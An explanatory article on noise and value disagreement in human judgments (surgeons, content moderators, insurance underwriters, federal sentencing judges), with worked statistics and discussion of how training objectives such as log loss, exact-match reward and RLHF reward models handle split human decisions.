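# Noise and inconsistency in human decisions used to train AI on value tradeoffs

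## What noise is, and what a model learns from inconsistent decisions

In the study of human decisions, noise is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. It occurs wherever people use judgment, including in tradeoffs, where serving one value means giving up some of another, such as liberty for safety or free speech for protection from harm. Two competent people can read the same file and reach opposite answers, and either may answer differently next month. Noise becomes a problem for AI when developers use such decisions as training targets, the answers a model learns to reproduce or predict.

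Surgeons can disagree widely about whether to operate. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a survey by Rutkow and colleagues, who asked American surgeons about 19 test cases. More than 90% of the surgeons agreed on only 5 of the cases. The majority was between 60% and 69% on 6 others, and below 60% on 2. When the surgeons were asked again, at least a fifth of the answers changed on 12 of the 19 cases. Carelessness is unlikely to explain this, because more than 95% of the surgeons agreed on 8 of 9 control cases.

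Suppose 60 out of 100 surgeons would operate on a patient and 40 would not. The 40 may have misread the evidence. All 100 may be unsure, with each answer depending on something incidental, such as how well the surgeon slept. Or the 40 may read the evidence exactly as the 60 do, but think that a small chance of disaster on the operating table outweighs years of moderate discomfort. A dataset with one anonymous answer per surgeon would look the same in all three cases. What a model learns from it depends on the training method, not on which explanation is true.

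### Noise, bias and value disagreement

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, a 2021 book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Bias, in their sense, is the average error that deciders share, in one direction. (A decider is anyone whose decisions researchers study or developers train on.) Noise is the scatter around that average. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the book's equation for total error:

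mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose one doctor predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for 12 days, another predicts 18, and the patient stays 10. The errors are 2 and 8. Their average, 5, is the bias. Each error is 3 away from that average, so the noise is 3. The mean squared error is (4 + 64)/2 = 34, which equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, 25 + 9.

Calculating that sum requires the right answer, 10 days, but a researcher can measure noise without it. The two doctors' forecasts can be seen to be 6 days apart before the patient goes home. The researcher can't detect bias until then, because if every doctor in the hospital overestimates by the same amount, their forecasts will still agree closely.

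Value disagreement, a stable difference in how people weigh competing values, fits this scheme badly because it also appears as scatter. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites Gilhooly and Sleeman's point that two judges who each follow a different fixed rule produce noise without any randomness. Whether such variation is unwanted depends on the purpose. A defendant can fairly complain if the sentence depends on which judge was free, however sincere both judges are. But a researcher who wants to know what a population values would lose the finding by removing the variation.

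### Splitting the scatter into parts

In a noise audit, several deciders independently decide the same cases. The resulting grid of answers allows a second equation from the book:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

System noise is all the variation between deciders on the same case. Level noise is the part that comes from some deciders being harsher or more generous on average. Pattern noise comes from deciders responding differently to particular kinds of case.

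In an invented example, four moderators each choose how many days to suspend two users for their posts. One post mocks a politician's illness, and the other publishes a private citizen's home address.

| | Mocking post | Address post | Decider's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 13 | 15 | 14 |
| Ben | 5 | 23 | 14 |
| Cleo | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| Dan | 11 | 29 | 20 |
| Case average | 12 | 22 | 17 |

On the mocking post, the four answers are 1, 7, 7 and 1 days from the case average, and the squares of those distances average 25. The address post also gives 25, so system noise is the square root of 25, or 5 days. In the right-hand column, every decider's average is 3 days from the overall average of 17, so level noise is 3 days and its square is 9.

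That leaves 16 for the square of pattern noise, which matches the cells. Ada's average is 3 days below the general average, so leniency alone would predict 12 − 3 = 9 days for the mocking post, but Ada gave 13, which is 4 more. Every other cell is also 4 days above or below its prediction, so pattern noise is 4, its square is 16, and 9 + 16 = 25.

Ben and Dan punish the exposure of an address far more than mockery, while Ada and Cleo barely distinguish the two. This could well be a value disagreement about privacy. It could also be that Ben and Dan were in a foul mood when the address post came up. Occasion noise, the variation in one decider's answers to the same case at different times, sits inside the pattern term, and only repeated cases can bring it out. If repeats in a large audit with these same totals showed an occasion noise of 2 days, it would account for 4 of the 16, leaving 12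 as stable pattern. (In a table as small as this one, moods would also leak into the deciders' averages and pass for level noise.)

It is easy to have a machine judge the same case more than once. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, three AI graders scored each of 1,200 responses three times. Real differences between the responses accounted for 67.2% of the variance in scores. Of the remaining third, 46% came from the same grader scoring the same response differently when asked again. For people, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively expect occasion noise to be a small share of the noise and stable pattern noise to be the largest.

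Stable pattern noise is also the kind of noise most likely to include unrecognized disagreement about values. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance. He counted the rest as noise, including each rater's idiosyncratic response to the person. This noise would also include the effect of a manager valuing reliability over flair. But a stable pattern can also be an error, as when someone misreads a rule the same way every time.

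A lot of the scatter in people's decisions is surely error. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) found level and pattern noise even when people judged whether simple sentences such as "He drinks milk" were plausible. The noise was enough to move estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4 percent. Professionals disagree too, even with money at stake. When underwriters at one insurer set premiums for the same invented customers, the premiums differed by a median of 55%.

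### Agreement and kappa

For yes-or-no decisions, studies usually report how often deciders agree, but the raw percentage can be badly misleading. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary specialists who examined 60 dogs for an eye abnormality and said whether each was fit to breed. On the left eyes, they agreed for 53 of the 60 dogs, or 88%.

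Chance would produce nearly all of that. One examiner passed 58 of the eyes and the other passed 53. Two people who handed out verdicts at those rates without looking at a dog would agree 86% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room the examiners filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For these two examiners it was 0.18. At least one examiner failed the eye in 8 cases, but both failed it in only one, so they hardly agreed on the verdict that would stop a dog from breeding. A program that passed every dog would match the first examiner 97% of the time and the second 88%, at least as often as the examiners matched each other, but its kappa with either would be 0.

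Kappa drops when one verdict is rare, even if the rate of agreement stays the same. Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the numbers so that passes and failures were about equally common, kept the agreement at 53 of 60, and got a kappa of 0.77. Kappas from different fields are therefore hard to compare unless the verdicts split in similar proportions.

### Imitation and learned rewards

Direct imitation is one of the two main ways developers train models on human decisions. It shows a model a case and trains it to give the answer the human gave. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes it as fitting a model to pairs of observations and expert actions, with no reward signal and no trial and error.

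The other route is to learn a reward first. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for language models. Developers fine-tune a model on good examples, then ask people to choose between pairs of its answers. They use those choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Standard pipelines fit the reward model to everyone's pooled choices, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) notes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions whether raters have stable preferences to pool.

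The usual reward model sets the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 at e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores it gives the two answers. If 60% prefer answer 1, the scores end up about 0.41 apart, which is ln(0.6/0.4). At this stage, the small gap between the scores still reflects how close the split was.

### What a 60/40 split teaches

With the hundred surgeons as training data, the result depends on the objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down.

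Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that the human chose. If the model puts probability q on operating, the average loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6, so the model learns the surgeons' 60–40 split. If the system then draws its answers at random from the learned probabilities, two runs on the same patient disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If the surgeons had firm views, each of them would have told the patient the same thing twice, so training has turned a disagreement about values between surgeons into occasion noise within a single system.

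An exact-match reward gives 1 for the human's answer and 0 for anything else. If 60% of people choose one answer and the model gives that answer with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest when q = 1. The model therefore learns to give the majority answer every time, and its perfectly consistent answers no longer show that 40% of people chose differently. The same information is lost with a log-loss model if its operators always take the most likely answer. In *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared log-loss training with exact-match reward on multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, using a measure of mismatch that is 0 when the predicted shares equal the human ones. One small language model scored 0.060 before training. Log-loss training lowered its score to 0.036, and exact-match reward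 raised it to 0.182.

Training through a learned reward also tends to favour the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues show that even when a reward model accurately records a 51/49 split, maximizing the reward alone gives the majority's answer every time. Developers normally add a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the result then depends heavily on the penalty's weight, β, which the surgeons were not asked about. In their case, the final odds on operating are the starting odds times 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. A model that starts at 50/50 ends at 60/40 if β is 1, and at about 98/2 if β is 0.1. If it starts at 70/30 against operating, a β of 1 leaves it at 39% in favour, so it chooses the surgeons' majority answer less than half the time.

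Developers sometimes remove disagreement from the data before training starts. If they keep only the majority's choice for each case, a 60/40 split is recorded the same way as a 99/1 split. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that models then earn the same reward for decisive answers to both cases.

Squared error applies when the decision is an amount. Suppose 60 moderators would leave an account alone and 40 would suspend it for 30 days. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the mean, 12 days, which nobody chose. If the moderators were all trying to estimate one correct figure, the mean would be a sensible estimate of it. If they instead hold two different policies, the mean is a compromise that neither group favors, though perhaps both could accept it. Some decisions have no acceptable midpoint. Datres and colleagues describe a robot arm that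 can reach the same spot with its joints in either of two positions, where the average of the two may not reach the spot.

Inconsistency causes another problem when decisions come in sequence. In *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) consider a driving model that learns from one expert who puts speed first and another who puts safety first. The model drives fast in some situations and cautiously in others, without any coherent weighting of the two. They prove that imitating pooled experts can produce behaviour that is worse on every objective than some available alternative, by a third of the largest total score possible, even with unlimited data. To avoid this, they pool the experts' data only where no conflict appears and train a separate model for each expert.

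When the data don't record who gave each answer, none of these objectives can distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within each person. Li and colleagues give the example of a Van Gogh painting that half of viewers call peaceful and half call sad. The frequencies would be the same whether there were two kinds of viewer or every viewer were torn. For the surgeons, learning which camp someone belongs to would provide 0.97 bits of information per answer if the camps are firm, and none if everyone is wavering.

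Li and colleagues also trained a model to list the beliefs behind a split in answers and estimate how common each belief is. It sorted the answers almost perfectly on an artificial task with known rules, but did less well on real paintings. For one landscape, it predicted that 41% of Arabic-language viewers would choose awe, when 80% did. It also estimated that 37% of people held a belief that favoured sadness, though no one had chosen sadness.

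### Which decisions are learnable

Training targets are learnable if a model can recover from them a stable rule that also holds on new cases. This requires the decisions to depend consistently on information the model has. Targets can be learnable even when a hundred surgeons split 60/40 on a type of case. If another hundred would split the same way, and would split 90/10 on some other recognizable type, the proportions follow a rule.

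On the 60/40 case, a model cannot guess an unnamed surgeon's answer correctly more than 60% of the time. Inoshita (2026) states the general limit in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, which is that the error rate against a randomly chosen person cannot fall below 1 minus the largest vote share. Two randomly chosen surgeons agree only 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16), so a model can exceed the rate of agreement between humans, which people often treat as its ceiling. The real ceiling is hard to estimate when each item has only three or four labels. For one program that labels the emotions in text, Inoshita's estimates of the unavoidable share of its errors ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the method. Only the claim that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable survived the strictest check.

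Telling the model which surgeon made each decision can raise the highest accuracy it can reach in predicting those decisions. If 60% of surgeons always choose one option and the rest always choose the other, this information raises the maximum from 60% to 100%. If each of a hundred surgeons instead chooses the first option 60% of the time, the maximum stays at 60% unless the model is also given the hour and the length of the shift. It can then learn to make its choice depend on those details, which no one wants.

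Random error does less damage than bias because it cancels out over many training problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) trained language models on problems with known answers and found that randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels left the direction of learning unchanged. Training did measurably worse with rewards that were biased the same way on every problem, for instance toward confident answers.

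The correct answers in that experiment were known. Some human decisions come close to this because they have a checkable outcome, a later event against which the decision can be scored. Dlugos and colleagues separate predictive judgments, which aim at a true value, from evaluative ones, such as fitting a sentence to a crime, where no true value exists. Even predictions often can't be checked. For example, nobody sees how a patient would have done on the treatment the doctor rejected. When the outcome is missing, researchers have to choose a substitute. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) treat the "true" label in subjective tasks as whatever a stated review procedure would assign. That makes the target definite, but it also makes the target depend on the values of whoever designed the procedure.

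We can usually check only one side of a tradeoff against what happens later. When a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether the defendant came back, so it can score the judge's forecast. But no later event shows how high the risk of flight must be to justify keeping a person in jail.

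## Insurance underwriters pricing the same risks

An insurance premium, like a bail decision, combines a forecast with a choice. The underwriter forecasts how much the insurer will pay out in claims, a forecast that can later be checked against actual claims. The underwriter also chooses how much profit to seek at the risk of losing the customer, and how much to charge for the possibility that the forecast is wrong.

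### The audit

The 55% gap between underwriters comes from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021). A large insurer had hired a consulting firm with which two of the book's three authors were affiliated. The insurer's executives accepted that their staff would never be perfectly consistent, but they doubted that the inconsistency was a serious problem and agreed to an experiment. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), an essay by the same three authors in the New York Times, dates the experiment to 2015.

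The underwriters priced financial risks, such as a bank's losses from fraud or rogue trading. At this insurer, whichever underwriter is free prepares the quote, so the customer's price depends partly on luck. For the audit, executives wrote detailed descriptions of cases like those their staff handled daily. Forty-eight underwriters had half a day to price two or three cases each, working alone. Nobody told them that the study was about consistency. Sixty-eight claims adjusters estimated the eventual cost of claims in the same way. An adjuster's estimate determines how much cash the insurer must hold in reserve and becomes an implicit goal in negotiations with the claimant.

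To compare two people who judged the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their figures by the average of the two. Quotes of $9,500 and $10,500 are $1,000 apart and average $10,000, so they differ by 10%. Most of the insurer's executives expected a difference of 10% or less, and 10% was also the median guess of 828 senior executives from various industries. The actual median was 55% for underwriters, as with quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, and 43% for claims adjusters.

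*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), a Harvard Business Review article with the same title as the later book, describes audits of two unnamed financial organizations. These are probably the same audits as the insurer's, because the numbers of staff and cases closely match those of its two groups. The article reports averages where the book reports medians.

| | Underwriters | Claims adjusters |
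|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | 68 |
| Cases | 4 | 6 |
| Decisions | 86 | 113 |
| Median difference (book) | 55% | 43% |
| Average difference (article) | 60% | 48% |
| Lowest and highest average for a single case (article) | 46% and 70% | 34% and 62% |
| Average among staff with five or more years' experience (article) | 62% | 46% |

Experienced staff disagreed about as much as everyone else. Kahneman and colleagues think this is because few professionals get quick, clear feedback. A loan officer, for example, may wait years to see whether a loan is repaid, and almost never learns what happened to an applicant the bank rejected.

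### Why high and low quotes do not cancel

Suppose an insurer should charge two customers $10,000 each to cover their risks, but quotes one $13,000 and the other $7,000. The average quote is right, but the first customer will probably go to a competitor, and the second will accept a policy priced $3,000 too low.

The customers' choices also turned noise into bias, since the average quote was $10,000 but the average price of the policies sold was $7,000. The economist John Kay (2021), in *Book Review*, calls this the winner's curse, meaning that an insurer is likely to have underpriced the business it wins. A pricing model trained only on policies the company sold would therefore learn from a sample skewed towards low quotes.

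The cost of this noise is uncertain, and the two estimates here are executives' guesses. Kahneman and colleagues asked executives at one organization to imagine a case with an ideal valuation of $100,000, and to estimate the cost of valuing it at $115,000 or $85,000 instead. Scaled up to a year's decisions, their answers implied a cost in the billions of dollars. *Noise* gives a lower figure, from a senior executive who put the annual cost in underwriting at hundreds of millions. On Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman suggested that the insurer had been saved by its competitors, which were probably noisy as well.

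### Deriving the error equation

The equation for total error, mean squared error = bias² + noise², takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose several underwriters price one risk, and underwriter *i* misses the right price by eᵢ. The average of these errors is the bias, b. Each error can then be written as b + dᵢ, where dᵢ is the underwriter's distance from the average quote. Squaring gives

eᵢ² = b² + 2b·dᵢ + dᵢ²

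Averaging over all the underwriters leaves the first term as b², because it is the same for everyone. The second term becomes zero, because differences from an average always sum to zero. The third becomes the average squared difference from the average quote, which is noise².

If the right price were $12,000, the quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 would have errors of −$2,500 and +$4,700. The bias, which is the average error, would be +$1,100, and each quote is $3,600 from the average quote of $13,100.

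mean squared error = (2,500² + 4,700²) / 2 = 14.17 million

bias² + noise² = 1,100² + 3,600² = 1.21 million + 12.96 million

Noise accounts for 91% of the total. If the right price were $20,000, both quotes would be too low and the bias would be −$6,900. Noise would still contribute 12.96 million, but that would be only 21% of a much larger total. If both underwriters had quoted their average, $13,100, the squared error would have fallen by 12.96 million whatever the right price was. This is the book's main argument for reducing noise before anyone knows the right answer.

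The argument depends on scoring errors by squaring them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that this suits pure forecasts better than premiums, because overpricing and underpricing may not be equally costly. *Signal failure*, a 2021 review of their book in *Prospect*, argued that it could therefore be a mistake for underwriters to converge on one price, which might be wrong in the more harmful direction.

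Even when errors have unequal costs, converging on the average quote costs no more than the separate quotes do on average, as long as each extra dollar of error costs at least as much as the one before. Pricing can violate that condition because once a quote is high enough to lose the customer, raising it further costs nothing. Suppose a policy costs the insurer $10,000 to provide and a competitor charges $12,000. An underwriter who quotes $11,500 wins the customer and earns $1,500. One who quotes $14,500 earns nothing, so the two earn $750 on average. If both quote their average of $13,000, the insurer loses the customer every time. The reviewer's worry is therefore justified for some quotes, even though the equation is correct.

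### What a pricing model would learn

A model trained on these quotes to minimize squared error would learn the average quote for each type of risk it could recognize. The two quotes above average $13,100. If the right price is $12,000, the squared error falls from 14.17 million to 1.21 million, but every such customer pays $1,100 too much. Sibony acknowledged in McKinsey Quarterly that an algorithm removes the noise but may itself be the product of biased human judgments.

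Even the average depends on how error is measured. Kay objects that the mean minimizes error only because the book measures error by squaring it. If a developer trains the model on the logarithms of prices, a common choice for amounts that vary by percentages, the best single prediction for the same two quotes is √(9,500 × 16,700), or about $12,600.

An insurer normally gets one quote per risk, so the model has to average quotes across similar risks. With underwriters this far apart, it would take well over a hundred comparable quotes for the average to typically fall within 5% of its long-run value. An insurer may not have that many for a risk as unusual as rogue trading.

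According to the book, there is a good chance that the average of many professionals' quotes is close to the best price. Older research gives a reason to doubt this, because insurers all tend to charge more when probabilities are ambiguous, meaning that nobody can state them precisely. In *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), actuaries asked to advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty suggested considerably higher prices when the probabilities were ambiguous than when they were well specified. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) found the same aversion to ambiguity among actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, which insure other insurers. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2019) describes this as a consistent result of such surveys. A model trained on the average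 quote would keep all of this shared markup.

It isn't obvious how much of the markup is a mistake. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a known, independent 1% chance of a claim. It can expect about 10 claims and will rarely see more than 20. Suppose instead that every policy has the same chance of a claim, which is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. The expected number is still 10, but the insurer will face either none or about 20. An insurer worried about insolvency has good reason to charge more in the second case.

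That reason disappears if the risks are perfectly correlated, as when every computer has the same part and either all of them fail or none do. If the probability of failure is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the chance that everything fails is 1%, the same as if the probability were known to be 1%. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, therefore gives no reason to charge more. Yet Hogarth and Kunreuther found that the actuaries' prices departed from the theory in this case. At least some of the markup is therefore hard to defend as prudence, but a model given only the final quotes can't be used to identify which part.

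*Noise* recommends keeping the forecast separate from the values. For example, engineers should calculate the most an elevator can carry before anyone chooses the safety margin. An insurer could likewise train a model on actual claims and have managers openly set the margin for profit and uncertainty. Reviewing the book for Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling similarly concluded that better data and better analysis of loan defaults would probably help more than training the underwriters.

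Kahneman and colleagues argue that a company may be able to build a formula without outcome data, by picking six to eight variables that clearly bear on the result, such as assets and debts for a loan default, and giving them equal weight. In many settings, such formulas are about as accurate as statistical models fitted to outcomes. Kay is more wary of replacing experienced people with formulas. He partly blames the financial crisis on bankers and regulators who trusted risk models built on historical data that the banks' own new practices had made irrelevant.

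The case file may also omit some of the reasons for a price. Kay points out that underwriters have to understand their competitors and clients as well as the risk. For instance, an underwriter may have quoted low because a rival was bidding. If the file doesn't mention the rival, the model will treat a deliberate commercial decision as noise. Some of the 55% gap could have a similar cause, because the underwriters in the audit all had the same information about each case but may have imagined different competitors.

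### Objections and limits

Kay doubts that a correct premium exists. Nobody knows the right price for an unusual risk, even after the policy has expired. A year without a fraud at a bank hardly shows whether the chance of one was 1% or 3%. The book also says that nobody could identify the best price for each case in the audit.

He also argues that an industry learns from variation, because insurers with good underwriters outperform the others. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein accept that this happens between competing companies, but not within one company, where chance decides which underwriter sets the price. Their argument is stronger for this insurer, because its executives had no idea how much their underwriters' prices differed and so could hardly have learned from the differences.

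However, a company that did keep track could learn how demand falls as the price rises, if the choice of underwriter is close to random. Similar customers would then receive different prices for no systematic reason, and the company could compare their responses. A model trained only to reproduce the average quote would not use this information.

The audit was small. Its 48 people gave 86 quotes, fewer than two each on average, so some underwriters must have priced fewer cases than the two or three that the book describes. That is too few quotes per person to separate level noise from pattern noise reliably. The book's main text mentions five cases for each group, but its notes give four for underwriters and six for adjusters. The individual quotes remain unpublished.

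Results from four financial risks at one insurer are a weak guide to car insurance, where companies can use vast numbers of past claims. Underwriters who can consult their colleagues may also differ less than people working alone in an experiment.

At least one other company has found similar results. Prompted by these findings, an asset management firm asked 42 of its experienced investors to value the same stock from a one-page description. The median difference between their valuations was 41%. The Actuaries Institute in Australia describes a separate survey that gives underwriters realistic cases and compares their answers with measures of their performance at work. This could help show whether underwriters who disagree with their colleagues are making mistakes or have noticed something the others missed.

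## Criminal sentencing before and after binding guidelines

No later event can show whether the right sentence for a crime was six years or nine. A judge has to weigh the gravity of the crime, the danger to the public, the defendant's background and the chance of reform. *A Judge's Attempt at Sentencing Consistency After Booker* calls these factors incommensurable, yet the judge must turn them into a number. Until 1987, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed their choice.

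### Fifty judges and the same files

Marvin Frankel, a federal judge in New York, was the best-known critic of this freedom. Frankel helped to organize an experiment among the judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, report what happened when 50 of them sentenced defendants from identical files, at a rate of five a week. Twenty of the files were real reports by probation officers, with names and dates changed. Three of those cases produced these prison terms, in years:

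| | Extortion | Bank robbery | Heroin dealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Twelfth most severe | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Twelfth least severe | 8 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Least severe | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges did not even agree on whether to send the defendant to prison.

Partridge and Eldridge found that almost every judge was relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others, so a few notoriously harsh or lenient judges do not explain the differences in sentences. This variation is pattern noise, probably with some occasion noise mixed in. Long experience on the bench did not reduce it, and regular discussion with colleagues apparently did not either. Judges in one New York district made a practice of discussing each case with two colleagues before sentencing, but they still differed widely when they sentenced alone for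 the experiment.

Prisoners at the time often served much less than the stated term. In the extortion case, the defendant would have become eligible for parole after anything from one year to six years and eight months, depending on the judge.

### The 208 judges

*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) studied federal judges from across the country. Interviewers visited 264 judges in the autumn of 1979, and the main analysis covers 208 of them. Each judge read 16 cards, each describing an invented offender in seven facts. One card described a first offender aged 18 to 24 who had followed others into a bank robbery and pleaded guilty. The robbery yielded less than $1,000, and someone was seriously hurt. Judges could combine prison, supervision and a fine, and the researchers asked how much time the offender should actually serve. The average prison term was 84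 months.

The article divides the variance in prison terms into three parts. The last column here gives each part as a standard deviation, calculated from the article's sums of squares and its 3,328 decisions (208 × 16).

| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between cases | 49,735 | 45% | 3.9 years |
| Judges' average severity (level noise) | 23,916 | 21% | 2.7 years |
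| Judges' responses to particular cases (pattern noise) | 37,985 | 34% | 3.4 years |

Level and pattern noise combine to give a system noise of 4.3 years, the square root of 2.7² + 3.4².

The article doesn't state the average gap between two judges' sentences in the same case, and popular accounts give different figures. Kahneman and colleagues put it at more than 3.5 years in their New York Times essay, while *Noise* gives 3.8 years. *Noise* multiplies its 3.4-year estimate of system noise by 1.128, which converts a standard deviation into the average gap between two random draws if the sentences are normally distributed.

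The estimate of 3.4 is too low. The book attributed 56% of the variance to differences between cases because it added 11 points to the article's 45% for combinations of facts, such as being an accomplice who pleaded guilty. The 45% already includes those combinations. The book gives the variance of the 16 case averages as 15, which is 45% of the article's total of 33.5.

With the correct system noise, the book's method gives a gap of 4.9 years. That is probably too high, because sentences are unlikely to follow a normal distribution. According to UChicago News, one case with an average sentence of 8.5 years drew a life sentence, and extreme terms raise the standard deviation more than the typical gap. The method also ignores that judges probably differed by more years on serious crimes than on minor ones. Allowing for both could lower the estimate to about 3.8 years, the figure the book reached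 with the wrong system noise. Without the individual sentences, the safest estimate is a gap of roughly four to five years on an average sentence of seven.

After the correction, pattern noise makes up 61% of the total, whereas the book calls the two kinds of noise approximately equal. The corrected figure fits better with what Partridge and Eldridge saw.

Some of the pattern noise was clearly systematic. Judges disagreed about how serious bank robbery is compared with fraud, and this accounted for 11.7% of all the variance in prison terms. Disagreement about how much a criminal record should matter accounted for another 4.8%. If the pattern noise were purely random, disagreement about each fact on the cards would have accounted for about 2.3%, which is pattern noise's 34% share of the variance divided by the 15 independent comparisons that 16 cases allow. Disagreement about the sum of money,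 the offender's age, the offender's role and the guilty plea each accounted for that much or less. The study therefore gives good evidence of stable disagreement about the type of crime, weaker evidence about the record, and almost none about the rest.

A card with seven facts is a poor substitute for a trial, and no one goes to prison because of the answer. Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided both problems by studying an exam in Poland. The 232 candidate judges had 390 minutes to sentence one defendant from a court file of over 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. The candidates were beginners, but they had good reason to guess what the examiners wanted, which should have made their answers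 more alike.

### Different aims of punishment

Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges what they hoped to achieve with four of their sentences. The main aim was general deterrence (discouraging other people from crime) in 33% of answers, deterring the offender in 22%, incapacitation (keeping the offender away from the public) in 19%, rehabilitation in 15%, and retribution (giving offenders what they deserve) in 11%. For the young bank robber, 39% of judges wanted to deter others and 25% wanted to rehabilitate the robber. More than half of the judges shared an aim in only 4 of the 16 cases.

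In about half of the cases, judges whose aim was incapacitation gave the longest terms, and those whose aim was rehabilitation usually gave the shortest. The statistical test was lenient, accepting up to a 20% risk of a false positive. This part of the noise looks like disagreement over values, but the judges named their aims after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked an aim to justify the sentence.

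The judges' general opinions suggest that much of the level noise has another source. Among 116 judges who answered all the relevant questions, opinions and region together explained about 40% of the variance in average severity. Political ideology and the importance judges attached to incapacitation and general deterrence accounted for 11.5 points of this. Beliefs about how well the system achieves its aims accounted for 15. For example, judges who thought the system was rehabilitating criminals gave longer sentences. Whether prison rehabilitates people is a factual question, so better evidence could in principle bring those judges closer together without changing anyone's values. (The split is approximate because the opinions overlap.)

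Judges can also agree about the crime and the aim of the sentence but disagree about how severe a given punishment is. A judge who thinks two years in prison is a terrible punishment may give two years where a colleague gives four, and both may believe they have been equally harsh.

### Binding guidelines

Congress imposed rules rather than leaving judges to become consistent gradually by following precedent. The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 created a commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes the grid of 258 boxes at their centre. The judge scored the offence on one axis and the offender's record on the other. The box where the two scores met gave a range of prison terms, with the top about 25% above the bottom. Judges could leave the range only in limited circumstances.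 For instance, a judge could go below it if the defendant had helped to prosecute someone else and the prosecutor agreed.

*Noise* points out that the commission based the guidelines on average sentences in past cases. The guidelines therefore resembled a model fitted by hand to earlier judges' decisions, including any racial discrimination in them.

Anderson and colleagues measured the guidelines' effect using the random assignment of cases to judges in many federal courts. Over time, judges in the same courthouse should get similar cases, so a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, under the guidelines, they differed by 11%, or 3.9 months. The gap fell by a third as a percentage but only by a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer.

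These gaps are far smaller than the four to five years between judges in the 1981 study, mainly because they are differences between averages over many cases. A judge who is hard on robbers and easy on fraudsters can have the same average as a colleague who does the opposite, so comparing averages captures level noise but misses most pattern noise. Averaging doesn't explain the whole difference, because the level noise in the 1981 study implies a gap of about three years, or 43%, between two judges' averages. The 1981 judges also came from all over the country, and southern judges gave much longer sentences than others.

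The guidelines may not have caused all of the change. Congress was also introducing mandatory minimum sentences, which limit judges too. Anderson and colleagues compared the sentences judges announced, not the time prisoners served. Before the guidelines, the parole board had already evened out some of the differences in time served, so those differences may have shrunk less than the differences in sentences.

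### After Booker

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they made judges increase sentences based on facts that no jury had found. The Court therefore made the guidelines advisory, so judges still had to calculate the range but no longer had to follow it.

Differences between judges grew again after the guidelines became advisory. *Noise* cites a study by the legal scholar Crystal Yang, who found that a relatively harsh judge gave sentences 2.8 months longer than an average judge did under binding guidelines, and that this difference doubled under advisory ones. In the federal court in Massachusetts, the judge's effect on sentence length also doubled. In cases there without a mandatory minimum, the more severe judges came to give sentences over two years longer than the more lenient ones did.

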